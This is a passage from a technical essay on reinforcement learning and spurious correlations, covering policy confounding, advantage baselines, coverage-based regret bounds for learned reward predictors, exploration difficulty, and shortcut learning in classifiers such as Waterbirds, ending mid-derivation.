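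The link from the signal to the first move exists only because of the policy. If the agent moves at random, the signal does not affect where it goes. Placing the agent at a goal is an intervention, so it also breaks the link. Location does affect reward, because the agent has to reach a goal to earn anything, but the association between the green goal and success depends on the policy. Suau and colleagues therefore draw the policy as the common cause of the variables in one state and those in the next.

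The problem can arise even when the agent can observe the relevant variable. In the T-Maze, the agent sees the signal but then forgets it, which turns the signal into a hidden variable. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a different case, in which the same action in the same state has different results because of a confounder the agent cannot observe.

Suau and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if a representation is $\pi$-Markov but keeps only some of the variables that a minimal Markov representation needs, then the policy confounds it. They assume the policy does not confound the representation and derive a contradiction. Under this assumption, the rewards and next steps must be the same whether the agent is observed with certain values of the kept variables or those values are forced on it. Forcing covers every state with those values, visited or not, so the representation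 predicts correctly in all of them and is Markov everywhere. This is a contradiction because the representation has fewer variables than a minimal one, which by definition stops being Markov if any variable is removed.

The proof is short because the definition of $do$ already includes the unvisited states. It also makes the theorem broader than the word "confounding" suggests, since the theorem covers the agent that never leaves the starting cell, where no two variables correlate. Similarly, in Diversion, another of the paper's mazes, the trained agent can ignore the part of its observation that gives the row, but only because it always stays in the top row.

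The T-Maze fault is harder to notice in a dataset than the Diversion fault. Someone inspecting the Diversion agent's records would see that the bottom row was missing. The T-Maze agent's records contain both signals and both goals, each as often as expected, and lack only the combinations of a signal with the wrong goal.

A settled policy can also make an irrelevant variable look sufficient. Suau and colleagues give the example of an agent that always starts in the same cell, takes the same steps and can see a clock. The agent can then infer its position from the time, so it can choose its actions and predict its rewards from the clock alone. If it falls one step behind, every position it later infers from the clock will be wrong.

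### When the habit forms

Confounding lets an agent drop a variable but doesn't guarantee that it will. Suau and colleagues think the agent is most likely to do so when a neural network or another fitted function represents its policy or its estimates of future reward. A network can learn to give the variable no weight, whereas a table with a separate entry for every state cannot merge states by ignoring a variable.

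The problem arises only if the training data also come from a narrow range of trajectories. *On-policy* methods are therefore more prone to it, because they update a policy using only data that the same policy has just collected. *Off-policy* methods can also learn from data collected by earlier policies, which made different mistakes and so visited different states.

Suau and colleagues see little reason for an agent to pick up the correlation while its policy is still changing, even with narrow data. The risk comes when the agent commits to one policy and keeps training on the same trajectories, because the network may then forget the signal's importance under the agent's earlier policies. They add that confounding earlier in training may stop the agent from improving further.

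### When the habit is harmless

Dropping the signal does no harm as long as the agent keeps to its two paths and the maze does not change. Suau and colleagues point out that it may even help if memory, computing power or data are limited, because the agent has less to remember and fewer variables to learn about.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise account of this saving. It defines an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier, as a folded page corner shows a reader that she has opened the book before. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed from it without losing information about the next observation. In one of its navigation tests, a simple agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward when it could see the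 shortest path marked on the ground than an agent with 64 weights per action earned without the marking.

The upper path in the T-Maze works like an artifact of the green signal, but a less reliable one. Being on that path guarantees that the signal was green only while the agent follows its usual policy, whereas the marked path in the earlier test was a fixed part of the environment.

Suau and colleagues call the ability to cope with such departures *out-of-trajectory generalisation*. In their example, a robot fetches coffee by a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy of a paper instead. The robot could always have taken that route. A wet floor or an order for a glass of water would test a broader kind of generalisation, because the robot has never trained on wet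 floors or fetched water. Suau and colleagues concede that blocking the corridor also changes the building, but they block it only to make the robot take another route.

A reward predictor needs this ability even if nothing blocks the corridor, because training a policy on its estimates is enough to take the agent off the usual routes.

### Giving rare pairs more weight

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau argues that the *advantage*, a standard device in policy training, also counteracts policy confounding. A *policy gradient* method adjusts a policy by making each sampled action more or less likely according to how well it turned out. One measure of this is $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Most methods instead use the advantage, which is $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ minus a *baseline*, usually $V^{\pi}$, the average of $Q^{\pi}$ over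 the actions the policy might take.

If $V^{\pi}$ depends on a representation $\Phi$, it is also an average over all the states that $\Phi$ does not distinguish, weighted by how often the policy visits them. Let $p=P^{\pi}(s,a\mid\Phi(s))$ be the share of one state–action pair in that average, and let $\tilde Q$ be the average of $Q^{\pi}$ over all the other pairs. Then $V^{\pi}(\Phi(s))=p\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)+(1-p)\,\tilde Q$, and subtracting this from $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ gives Suau's theorem:

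$$A^{\pi}_{\Phi}(s,a)=(1-p)\,\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\tilde Q\big).$$

Common pairs make up much of the average they are compared with, so their advantages shrink, while a rare pair keeps almost its full difference from the others.

Suau's example is a corridor called Key2Door, with a key at the left end and a door at the right. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without, and each step reduces the reward by 0.01. In training, the agent always starts near the key. At location 6, next to the door, even a random agent has the key on 83% of its visits. The table lists Suau's values for that agent when the representation includes only location. The shares of visits with the key follow from the random agent going left or right equally often.

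| At location 6 | Share $p$ | $Q$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, go right | 0.416 | 1 | 0.305 |
| Key, go left | 0.416 | 0.662 | −0.033 |
| No key, go right | 0.084 | 0 | −0.695 |
| No key, go left | 0.084 | 0.038 | −0.657 |

For going right with the key, the other three pairs have an average $Q$ of 0.477, so the theorem gives $(1-0.416)(1-0.477)=0.305$. For going right without it, the other three average 0.758, which gives $(1-0.084)(0-0.758)=-0.695$. The failed attempt at the door now counts more than twice as much as the successful one. With raw $Q$ values, the failed attempt would not count at all, because its $Q$ is 0 and the size of the update is proportional to $Q$.

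The advantage can be negative for a correct move. An agent without the key should go left to fetch it, but the advantage of doing so is −0.657, so an update on that single sample makes going left less likely. Without the key, both moves do worse than the average at location 6, and only the 0.038 difference between their advantages favours going left. This difference is larger for better policies. For a policy that takes the best action 90% of the time, the advantages without the key are −0.235 for left and −0.994 for right.

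### Samples and the exact gradient

Subtracting a baseline does not change the exact gradient, which is the average update over all possible samples. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0, and any amount subtracted equally for every action cancels out. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action.

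The Key2Door numbers confirm this. Suppose a single number sets the random agent's preference for going right at location 6. Each sample of going right then changes this number by half the weight of the sample, and each sample of going left changes it by minus half. With $Q$ as the weight, the average update is

$$\tfrac12\big[0.416(1-0.662)+0.084(0-0.038)\big]=0.069.$$

With the advantages from the table as weights, the average is also 0.069.

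But an agent learns from small batches, which can leave out the rare pairs. Under the policy that takes the best action 90% of the time, the agent arrives at location 6 without the key on fewer than one visit in 2,000, so even 32 visits have less than a 2% chance of including such a case. In a batch without one, each sample of going right with the key has a weight of 1 if the method uses $Q$ and 0.006 if it uses the advantage. Using raw $Q$ values therefore strengthens the habit of going right at location 6 far more than using the advantage does before any counterexample appears.

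Actions that the agent happens to sample early can become self-reinforcing in this way. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a choice between two levers that pay 1 and 0. Subtracting a baseline of −1 turns the payoffs into 2 and 1, so pulling either lever makes the agent more likely to pull it again. In 5% to 22% of runs, depending on the step size, the agent settled on the lever that paid nothing. These runs used natural policy gradient, and the paper proves a more favourable result for ordinary policy gradient. It also reports that two baselines could add equal amounts of noise and still lead to very different learning, so reducing noise is not the only benefit of a good baseline.

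The theorem depends on how the engineers compute the advantage. Many versions of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. Suppose a batch contained ten visits to location 6, all with the key, and the agent went right on nine of them. Rescaling would raise the advantage of going right from 0.006 to about 0.33, undoing most of the reduction. Suau suggests that this is why PPO agents still formed habits in the earlier experiments. The theorem also assumes that $Q$ comes from complete recorded episodes, which reflect the full state. If a network estimates $Q$ from the same reduced representation, the theorem no longer holds in this form.

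### Pairs that never occur

A pair that the policy never visits has $p=0$, so the theorem gives it the largest possible factor, 1. The factor has no effect, because an update contains terms only for pairs in the batch, and an unvisited pair is never in the batch. As a remedy, Chung and colleagues propose making sure the agent samples every action often enough.

Once the T-Maze agent has fully committed to its two paths, every location it passes through after the start occurs with only one signal and one action. For these pairs $p=1$ and the advantage is zero, so training stops changing the policy there. The advantage may therefore help mainly by preserving what the network learned about the signal while it was still exploring. A reward predictor fit from scratch to the committed agent's records has no such earlier learning to preserve, because the signal never made a difference in its data.

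## Theory: when decisive states stay unseen, and what the error costs

The weights in the corridor example came from unlimited data. An engineer has a limited number of episodes, which may not include a rare state at all. The harm from missing that state depends on where the agent goes when it acts on the predictor.

### The chance of missing the far state

Every episode in the corridor ends with one reward, and under the random policy that reward comes from $s_B$ with probability $q=1/(2^n+1)$. The chance that $N$ episodes include no visit to $s_B$ is

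$$(1-q)^N.$$

For $n=10$, a dataset of 1,000 episodes misses $s_B$ with probability 0.38, and the engineer needs about 3,070 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one visit. For $n=20$ she needs about 3.1 million, because each extra corridor state roughly doubles the number of episodes required.

One visit to $s_B$ is enough if $f_1$ is never wrong, as Volodin and colleagues point out, but it has little effect when $p=0.05$. Suppose the agent visits $s_B$ in one of 1,000 episodes, and $f_1$ is correct there. In the other 999 it visits $s_C$, where $f_1$ is wrong 50 times. Least squares then gives $f_1$ a weight of about 0.02, compared with 0 if the agent had never visited $s_B$.

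### Locks, chests and corridors

The corridor resembles a standard hard case for exploration called the combination lock. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), one action at each of $H$ steps leads onward, the other ends the episode, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. An agent that does not adapt its exploration has to guess all $H$ correct actions in a single episode. A common method, $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally takes a random one. On the lock, its *regret*, the true reward lost by not following the best policy, grows exponentially with $H$. When each choice doesn't affect later ones, the same method is only somewhat slow.

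*Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested agents on a lock with four actions per step. With 20 levels, random actions reach the reward about once in a million episodes, which is about how often the random agent reaches $s_B$ when $n=20$. DQN, a widely used deep-learning agent, did best there with almost no random exploration. It apparently reached more of the lock by acting greedily than by acting at random.

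*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives the example of a boat that starts in the top-left corner of an $N\times N$ grid. Each move takes it one row down and one column left or right, and each move right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$. A chest in the bottom-right corner is equally likely to hold treasure (reward $1$) or a bomb (reward $-1$). A random agent reaches the chest with probability $(1/2)^N$, so for $N=50$ it needs about $10^{15}$ episodes on average (the paper's "over a quintillion" is a thousand times too many). An agent that always follows its current best estimate never goes there, because the chest is worth 0 on average and moving right is penalized. But an agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise moves right whenever it knows how, and finds out what the chest holds within $N$ episodes.

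So the exponential learning time comes from the way the agent explores as much as from the environment. Koenig and Simmons (1993) had already argued this in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, against earlier work that found learning from scratch takes exponential time. A simple change to the task representation or to the agent's starting estimates was enough to make such problems tractable. In the later version, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996), the change to the task is a small penalty for every action. When estimates start at zero, the penalty makes actions the agent has tried look worse than untried ones, so it keeps trying new ones.

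These methods direct agents toward higher reward, but a decisive state doesn't have to give more reward than other states. State $s_B$ gives a reward of 1, the same as $s_C$, and is further away. An optimistic agent that starts with 1 as the known maximum reward has no reason to walk the corridor. Without that bound, it might go once and never return. An exploration method can therefore find the best policy quickly and still leave the reward predictor untested in the decisive state.

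The worst case is also not typical. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) starts from the observation that practical deep reinforcement learning often relies on random exploration, even though theory predicts that this takes exponentially many samples in the worst case. The lock shows what can happen in a long chain with no partial rewards, but how many real tasks contain such a chain is an empirical question.

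### Other reasons for an empty cell

Much of the corridor's difficulty comes from its resets to $s_A$. If a wrong action moved the agent back only one state, the random agent would reach $s_B$ before $s_C$ with probability $1/(n+2)$. For $n=10$, that is one episode in 12 instead of one in 1,025. Engineers also add resets when they cut episodes short. Reaching $s_B$ takes eleven moves when $n=10$, so a limit of ten moves would make $q$ exactly 0.

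Early commitment has a similar effect. If the agent explores at random for 100 episodes and then always goes to $s_C$, it has about a 9% chance of ever seeing $s_B$, no matter how many more episodes it runs.

Many training procedures also discard old data and store only the most recent episodes, so $N$ in the formula is the size of the store, not the length of training. Volodin and colleagues tried stores of 10 to 5,000 episodes in their grid-world experiments. In the corridor with $n=10$, a store of 10 random episodes would lack $s_B$ 99% of the time, and a store of 5,000 would lack it less than 1% of the time. If the policy has stopped exploring, new episodes eventually replace the decisive ones even in the larger store.

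Woo, Joshi and Chi (2026), in *Exploration via Exploitation*, note that exploratory actions in robotics or clinical trials can be risky, unethical or expensive, so practitioners often prefer a greedy policy even though theory favours exploration. Woo and colleagues propose using many greedy agents with different goals. If the goals are diverse enough, the agents' ordinary behaviour together covers every reachable state and action, and no agent has to explore on purpose. If the goals are too alike, coverage can collapse. In the newcomer's town, a neighbour who works by the canal would pass the canal café every day. But the agents in this scheme already know their own rewards and share only what they learn about how the environment responds to actions, so the neighbour's walks would help to fit the newcomer's reward predictor only if somebody scored the café's coffee by her taste.

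### From prediction error to lost reward

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the reward that the predictor estimates for it. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest estimate, which is the one the agent will follow. Adding and subtracting the two estimates gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

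The left side is the regret. The middle bracket on the right cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate of any policy. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the predictor underestimates the best policy plus the amount by which it overestimates the chosen one. Errors in states that neither policy visits do not enter this bound.

The engineer knows neither of these errors. She knows the mean loss on the collected data, and to get from one to the other she needs the *coverage coefficient*,

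$$C(\pi)=\max_s \frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{d^{\text{data}}(s)},$$

which is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits some state more often than the data do. If the data contain no visits to a state that $\pi$ reaches, $C$ is infinite. A policy's mean squared error is at most $C(\pi)$ times the mean loss on the data, since no state can count more than $C(\pi)$ times as heavily as before.

For an agent that walks straight to $s_B$ when $n=10$, $C$ is 1,025. The fitted predictor's mean loss was 0.00096, so by the bound its loss in $s_B$ can be at most $1{,}025\times0.00096=0.98$. The actual loss there is 0.96, close to the bound because almost all of the predictor's error is in that one state.

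Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a bound of this kind for the simpler setting where the agent sees a situation, such as a prompt, and makes one choice. They define coverage slightly differently, as the average over situations of one divided by the probability that the collecting policy took the action. If $\gamma^2$ bounds the mean squared error, an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate has regret of at most $2\sqrt{C-1}\,\gamma$, where $C$ bounds the coverage of the actions that each candidate predictor would rank first. The $-1$ appears because they count only errors in the differences between actions, since adding the same amount to every action's estimate in a situation changes no choice.

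### Four cafés

A loss of 0.96 in $s_B$ does not reduce the agent's reward as long as $s_C$ is available. The predictor estimates about 1 for $s_C$ and about 0.02 for $s_B$, so the agent goes to $s_C$ and receives 1, the maximum possible. Likewise, the newcomer who believes that only chalkboard cafés serve good coffee gets coffee as good as she would if she knew about the beans.

Now suppose the corner café closes, and her only alternative to the canal is instant coffee at home, which is certain to be worth 0.1. She compares 0.1 with 0.02 and stays at home, although she could get a cup worth 1 by the canal.

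Or suppose all the old cafés are open and a new one has two chalkboards and bad coffee. In the corridor, this corresponds to a state with $f_1=0$ and $f_2=2$. The linear predictor multiplies $f_2$ by its weight of 0.98 and estimates a reward of 1.96, nearly twice the highest recorded reward, so the agent goes there and receives no reward.

| Options | Agent's choice | Underestimate of best policy | Overestimate of chosen policy | Regret |
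|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_B$ and $s_C$ | $s_C$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $s_B$ and a sure 0.1 | the sure 0.1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.9 |
| $s_B$, $s_C$ and a state with $f_2=2$ | the state with $f_2=2$ | 0 | 1.96 | 1 |

All three rows use the same predictor, with the same test loss on data from the old policy, and only the options change. In the last row, $C$ is infinite because no recorded state had $f_2=2$, and the estimate there comes entirely from the assumption that the relation is a straight line. A different kind of model might have estimated 1 or 0, with no more evidence.

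### Why overestimates attract the agent

An underestimate does harm only if it makes the agent miss a state the best policy would have used. An overestimate does harm in any state the agent can reach, as long as it is large enough to make that state look best. This difference matters more when the agent has more options. Suppose one known state has reward 1 and the agent can also reach unseen states with reward 0. For each unseen state, the predictor has an independent 1% chance of estimating the reward above 1. The agent then chooses wrongly 1% of the time with one unseen state, 63% of the time with 100, and more than 99% of the time with 500. The chance that the predictor underestimates the one good state does not grow with the number of bad ones.

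If people keep labelling what the agent does, the balance changes. The agent visits the café with two chalkboards, the bad score goes into the data, and the next predictor corrects the overestimate. The agent has no reason to visit the canal, so the underestimate there can last indefinitely. Overestimates are the main risk when engineers fit a predictor once and then optimise against it, while repeated labelling tends to remove overestimates but leave underestimates, so the agent keeps missing good options.

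A cautious agent can deduct from a policy's estimated value when the data cover that policy poorly. Lee and colleagues analyse one such rule, *pessimism*, which chooses the policy with the highest $\hat J(\pi)-\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}$. Its regret bound depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. For the café with two chalkboards the deduction is infinite, so the agent avoids it. For $s_B$ the deduction is $0.031\times32$, or about 0.99, so the agent avoids that too. Had the predictor correctly estimated 1 for $s_B$ with the same $\gamma$, the agent would still have preferred the instant coffee. Pessimism stops the agent from being drawn to overestimates, but it also makes the agent miss more opportunities. The engineer must know the collecting policy and have a usable bound on the predictor's error, and Lee and colleagues concede that both may be hard to get.

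### When more coverage is not the remedy

A collecting policy can mislead a predictor even when every combination is common, as Lee and colleagues show with a constructed case. This version scales their numbers to marks out of ten. Half the cafés in a town are good and half are bad, and in both kinds filter coffee is 1.25 marks better than espresso.

| | Filter | Espresso |
|---|---|---|
| Good cafés | 8.75 | 7.5 |
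| Bad cafés | 1.25 | 0 |

The newcomer orders espresso on three quarters of her visits to good cafés and on one quarter of her visits to bad ones. Her espressos therefore average 5.6 marks and her filter coffees 3.1. A predictor that uses only the drink will fit her scores best by preferring espresso, and she will lose 1.25 marks on every cup by following it, however many cups she scores. Even the rarest combination of café and drink makes up an eighth of her data. Her ordering habits make espresso a spurious feature, because the kind of café affects both what she orders and how much she enjoys it.

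Comparing two drinks from the same café solves the problem because the café's quality cancels out of the difference. Lee and colleagues prove that, in this example, regression on such differences identifies the better action with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast, while regression on individual scores keeps selecting the worse one. The choice between scores and comparisons therefore matters when something unmeasured raises or lowers every option in a situation. But Lee and colleagues also find linear cases without such a disturbance in which individual scores give the better predictor.

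### A limit for every learner

One might hope that a cleverer learning method could turn a low average error into a low regret. Lee and colleagues prove that no method can do so in every case. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the best of $M$ candidate predictors, $R_{\max}$ the highest reward and $N$ the number of labelled examples. For any learner there is a true reward function for which the expected regret is at least

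$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\sqrt{C\varepsilon}+R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\log_2 M}{N}}\right).$$

Only the second term shrinks as data accumulate. The first comes from a construction in which the collecting policy takes one of two actions only once in $C$ times. In half the situations, by frequency, this rare action is slightly better or slightly worse than the common one, but all the candidate predictors rate the two as equal. An error of size $g$ on an action this rare adds only about $g^2/C$ to the mean squared error, so $g$ can be large even when the mean is small. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01, the difference between the two actions is 0.14. The construction spreads these differences over so many separate situations that the learner can hardly tell from the data which action is better in each. It has to guess, and it loses the whole difference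 whenever it guesses wrong.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It requires the number of situations to grow with $N$, so it does not prove that regret persists in one fixed environment as data accumulate. It also applies only when $\varepsilon$ is at most $R_{\max}^2/(32C)$, and the corridor's loss of 0.00096 at $n=10$ is about thirty times that limit. The constant of 1/48 makes the guaranteed regret small. The form $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ still carries over. It also appears in the upper bound for pessimism, so a guarantee this general must depend on both coverage and the error of the best candidate. The paper is a recent preprint. According to its disclosure, AI tools supplied critical parts of some proofs, and at least two authors then checked them.

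The result does not contradict Amortila and colleagues' work on misspecification amplification. Their improved regression method bounds the error from misspecification in terms of the best model's largest error in any state, which in this construction is already of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$.

### Rare in the data or rare everywhere

State $s_B$ is rare only under some policies, but other states are hard to reach under every policy and need different treatment. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) call a state *$\delta$-significant* if some policy reaches it at a given step with probability at least $\delta$. In their example, even the best available action leads to a particular state with probability only $10^{-6}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error in that state's reward can change the value of any policy by at most $10^{-6}$.

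They show that an agent can ignore such states. To find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, they set $\delta=\epsilon/(2SH^2)$, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ the number of steps. Even if the agent is wrong about every neglected state at every step, and loses all the remaining reward each time, the total loss is $S\times H\times\delta\times H=\epsilon/2$.

For the significant states, they give a method of data collection that does not depend on the task's reward. For each state in turn, the agent learns policies that reach it, using a reward given only for reaching that state. It then gathers its dataset by following policies drawn at random from this collection. For every significant state, $C$ is then at most $2SAH$, where $A$ is the number of actions. In the corridor with $n=20$, this bound is 2,112, compared with about a million for the random policy. The drawback is that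 the number of episodes grows with $S^2$, while learning to maximise one reward function known in advance takes a number that grows with $S$.

Jin and colleagues consider the reward easy to learn once the agent has visited every significant state often enough. That is true if the learner keeps a separate reward estimate for each state, but the corridor's predictor does not.

A rare catastrophe is an exception to the rule about ignoring states, because it breaks the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a state has a probability of one in a million and a reward of −10 million, it lowers the expected reward by 10, which is more than any difference between the agent's ordinary choices. Dividing all rewards by 10 million restores the assumption, but it also shrinks the ordinary differences by that factor, so $\epsilon$ must shrink equally. The required number of episodes grows at least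 with $1/\epsilon^2$, so the guarantee would need at least $10^{14}$ times as many. The agent can't realistically learn about the catastrophe by collecting data, so somebody has to tell it. This matters only if the agent's choices affect the catastrophe's probability, because a danger that is equally likely under every policy lowers all their values by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

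### Two rewards that fit every visit

In the extreme case, the agent has never been to $s_B$ and $f_1$ has no noise, so $p$ and $q$ are both 0. The rules "reward wherever they roast their own beans" and "reward wherever there is a chalkboard" then both fit every visit perfectly.

The fitting procedure will still return an answer, but the evidence doesn't determine which one. A penalty on the squared weights selects 1/2 for each feature. Volodin and colleagues instead penalize the absolute size of the weights. That penalty is the same for every pair of non-negative weights that sum to 1, so it doesn't break the tie.

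Suppose the agent must now choose between $s_B$ and a café that has a chalkboard but buys its beans. One hypothesis assigns these states rewards of 1 and 0, respectively, and the other assigns them 0 and 1. Any rule the agent uses, including a coin toss, has an expected regret of at least 1/2 under one of the two hypotheses. The lower bound of Lee and colleagues repeats this choice across many situations.

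The dilemma arises only if the data contain no decisive state, nothing known beforehand favours either hypothesis, the agent later faces a choice on which the hypotheses disagree, and it cannot check first. The second condition often fails because people know things that are not in the dataset. Anyone who knows about roasting, for example, would favour the hypothesis about the beans. The third condition fails if an engineer confines the agent to states like those it has already visited, but the agent can then never use the canal café.

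Giving up the last condition is often the easiest way to avoid the problem. With no noise in $f_1$, the agent can learn which hypothesis is correct from one walk along the corridor, which takes eleven moves when $n=10$. But the agent must keep both hypotheses open long enough to see that the walk is worth making, and somebody must supply the true reward when the agent arrives. An agent that optimises a finished predictor doesn't keep both hypotheses open and receives no true reward, so it relies on the predictor's estimate for $s_B$, even though that estimate is the one in doubt.

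## Experiments on fixed datasets: why a few counterexamples may not be enough

Most research on spurious features uses fixed datasets of labelled images or sentences, so no one can collect new cases to find out which feature matters. Researchers use these datasets to study *shortcut learning*, in which a model comes to depend on a spurious feature. Their models are usually classifiers, which assign each input to a category instead of estimating a reward. The datasets contain some counterexamples, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, but the models often fail on new cases of the same sort.

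### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to say whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the group sizes, although in the wrong order. Matched to the right groups, they are:

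| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird's body determines the label in every image, so this robust feature predicts it perfectly. The background is the spurious feature, and only the 240 images where the bird and background disagree distinguish the two features.

A standard image network, trained to minimise the average loss, classified every training image correctly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in the training data. Its accuracy in the worst group, called the *worst-group accuracy*, was only 60.0%, which makes the *worst-group error* 40%. The average stays high despite these errors because waterbirds on land are only about 1% of the data.

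This need not contradict the $p=0$ result that a learner with a perfect robust feature ignores the spurious one, however rare the decisive cases are. That result assumes unlimited data and a learner that always finds the lowest loss, and real training can violate both assumptions.

### Giving up on the rare group or memorising it

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images, so a model that cannot fit every image can lower its average loss by fitting the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong as usual. Average test accuracy was still 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. As in the corridor with a positive $p$, the model could not reach zero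 loss, so these experiments do not test the $p=0$ result.

The network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy had fitted all 56 waterbirds on land, so their small share of the average loss cannot explain why it did poorly on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) that large models *memorise* the rare images by their accidental details and still use the background to classify everything else. In one experiment, they gave every group equal weight and varied the size of the model. A small model misclassified 17.7% of the training images and 26.6% of the test images in its worst group. Models large enough to fit every training image misclassified at least 42.4% of the test images in their worst group.

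Their explanation depends on how much each strategy leaves to memorise. A model that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 images where the background misleads, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which it can't identify the bird. If that is one image in ten, it has about 480 to memorise, so relying on the background takes less memorising. The two strategies leave the same number to memorise when the bird is unclear in 5% of images, the same rate at which the background misleads. In the corridor, too, the feature that failed less often got the heavier weight.

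They prove a version of this argument for linear classifiers, in which memorising an image requires extra weight and training tends towards small weights. Their theorem assumes that the robust feature is noisy, so it does not affect the $p=0$ result. In simulated data, larger models no longer did worse on the rare groups when the researchers removed the spurious feature or made the groups equal in size.

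### Simple features first

A network can rely on a spurious feature even when a robust feature predicts the answer perfectly, if the spurious one is much easier to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the categories. They built a dataset with one simple feature that is right at most 95% of the time and many complex features that are each always right. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% test accuracy, but networks trained on all the features reached only about 95%. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the accuracy of these networks to chance, which shows that they weren't using the complex features.

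This preference for features that are easy to learn is called *simplicity bias*, and it makes the $p=0$ result fail. The data contained perfectly predictive features and cases where the simple feature failed. Training accuracy was still above 98%, so the networks must have fitted most of those cases in a way that did not carry over to new data. Once a model fits a finite training set almost perfectly, switching features can reduce the loss very little. Shah and colleagues tried many training settings and found none that helped, though they note that this does not prove none exists.

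### Margins

Bias can survive even when the robust feature is both perfect and simple. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from an example with four kinds of case. In Waterbirds terms, the shape feature is $1$ for every waterbird and $-1$ for every landbird, and the background feature is $1$ for water and $-1$ for land. A linear classifier multiplies these features by weights $w_s$ and $w_b$, adds the results and predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive. The *margin* of an image is how far its total lies on the correct side of zero. The margin is $w_s+w_b$ for the common images, where the background matches the bird, and $w_s-w_b$ for the rare ones, where it doesn't.

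The usual loss for classifiers is the log loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for an image with margin $m$. It keeps falling as margins grow, so training never reaches a minimum. If some linear classifier classifies every training image correctly, long training leads toward the *max-margin* classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given overall size. In the four-case example, the smallest margin is largest when $w_b=0$, so the max-margin classifier does not use the background, however rare the exceptions are. This agrees with the $p=0$ result.

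In real images the shape is sometimes faint. Suppose the faintest reading among the thousands of common images is 0.2, while the few rare images all happen to read at least 1. A classifier that uses shape alone needs $w_s=5$ to give every image a margin of at least 1. The weights $w_s=1.67$ and $w_b=0.67$ also achieve this and are much smaller overall, so max-margin training selects them. The classifier then gets a new image from a rare group wrong whenever the image's shape reading is below 0.4, even though the reading indicates the correct class.

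This mechanism also breaks the $p=0$ result, but only when data is limited. If the rare groups had enough images to include some as faint as 0.2, the best $w_b$ would be 0 again. Copying the existing rare images does not help, because it adds no faint ones.

A model can rely on a spurious signal despite counterexamples even when it has fewer adjustable weights than training examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input always matched the correct label, and another gave a stronger signal that matched it 90% of the time. After 50,000 passes, the classifier was right on all the training examples but on fewer than 40% of the examples in a test set where the stronger signal was usually wrong.

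### Slow convergence

Even with unlimited data, training may stop long before the spurious weight becomes negligible. Take the four-case example again, with a share $q$ of rare cases and both weights starting at 0. For the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, which behaves much like the log loss, gradient descent in very small steps gives

$$w_s+w_b=\ln\big(1+2(1-q)t\big),\qquad w_s-w_b=\ln(1+2qt),$$

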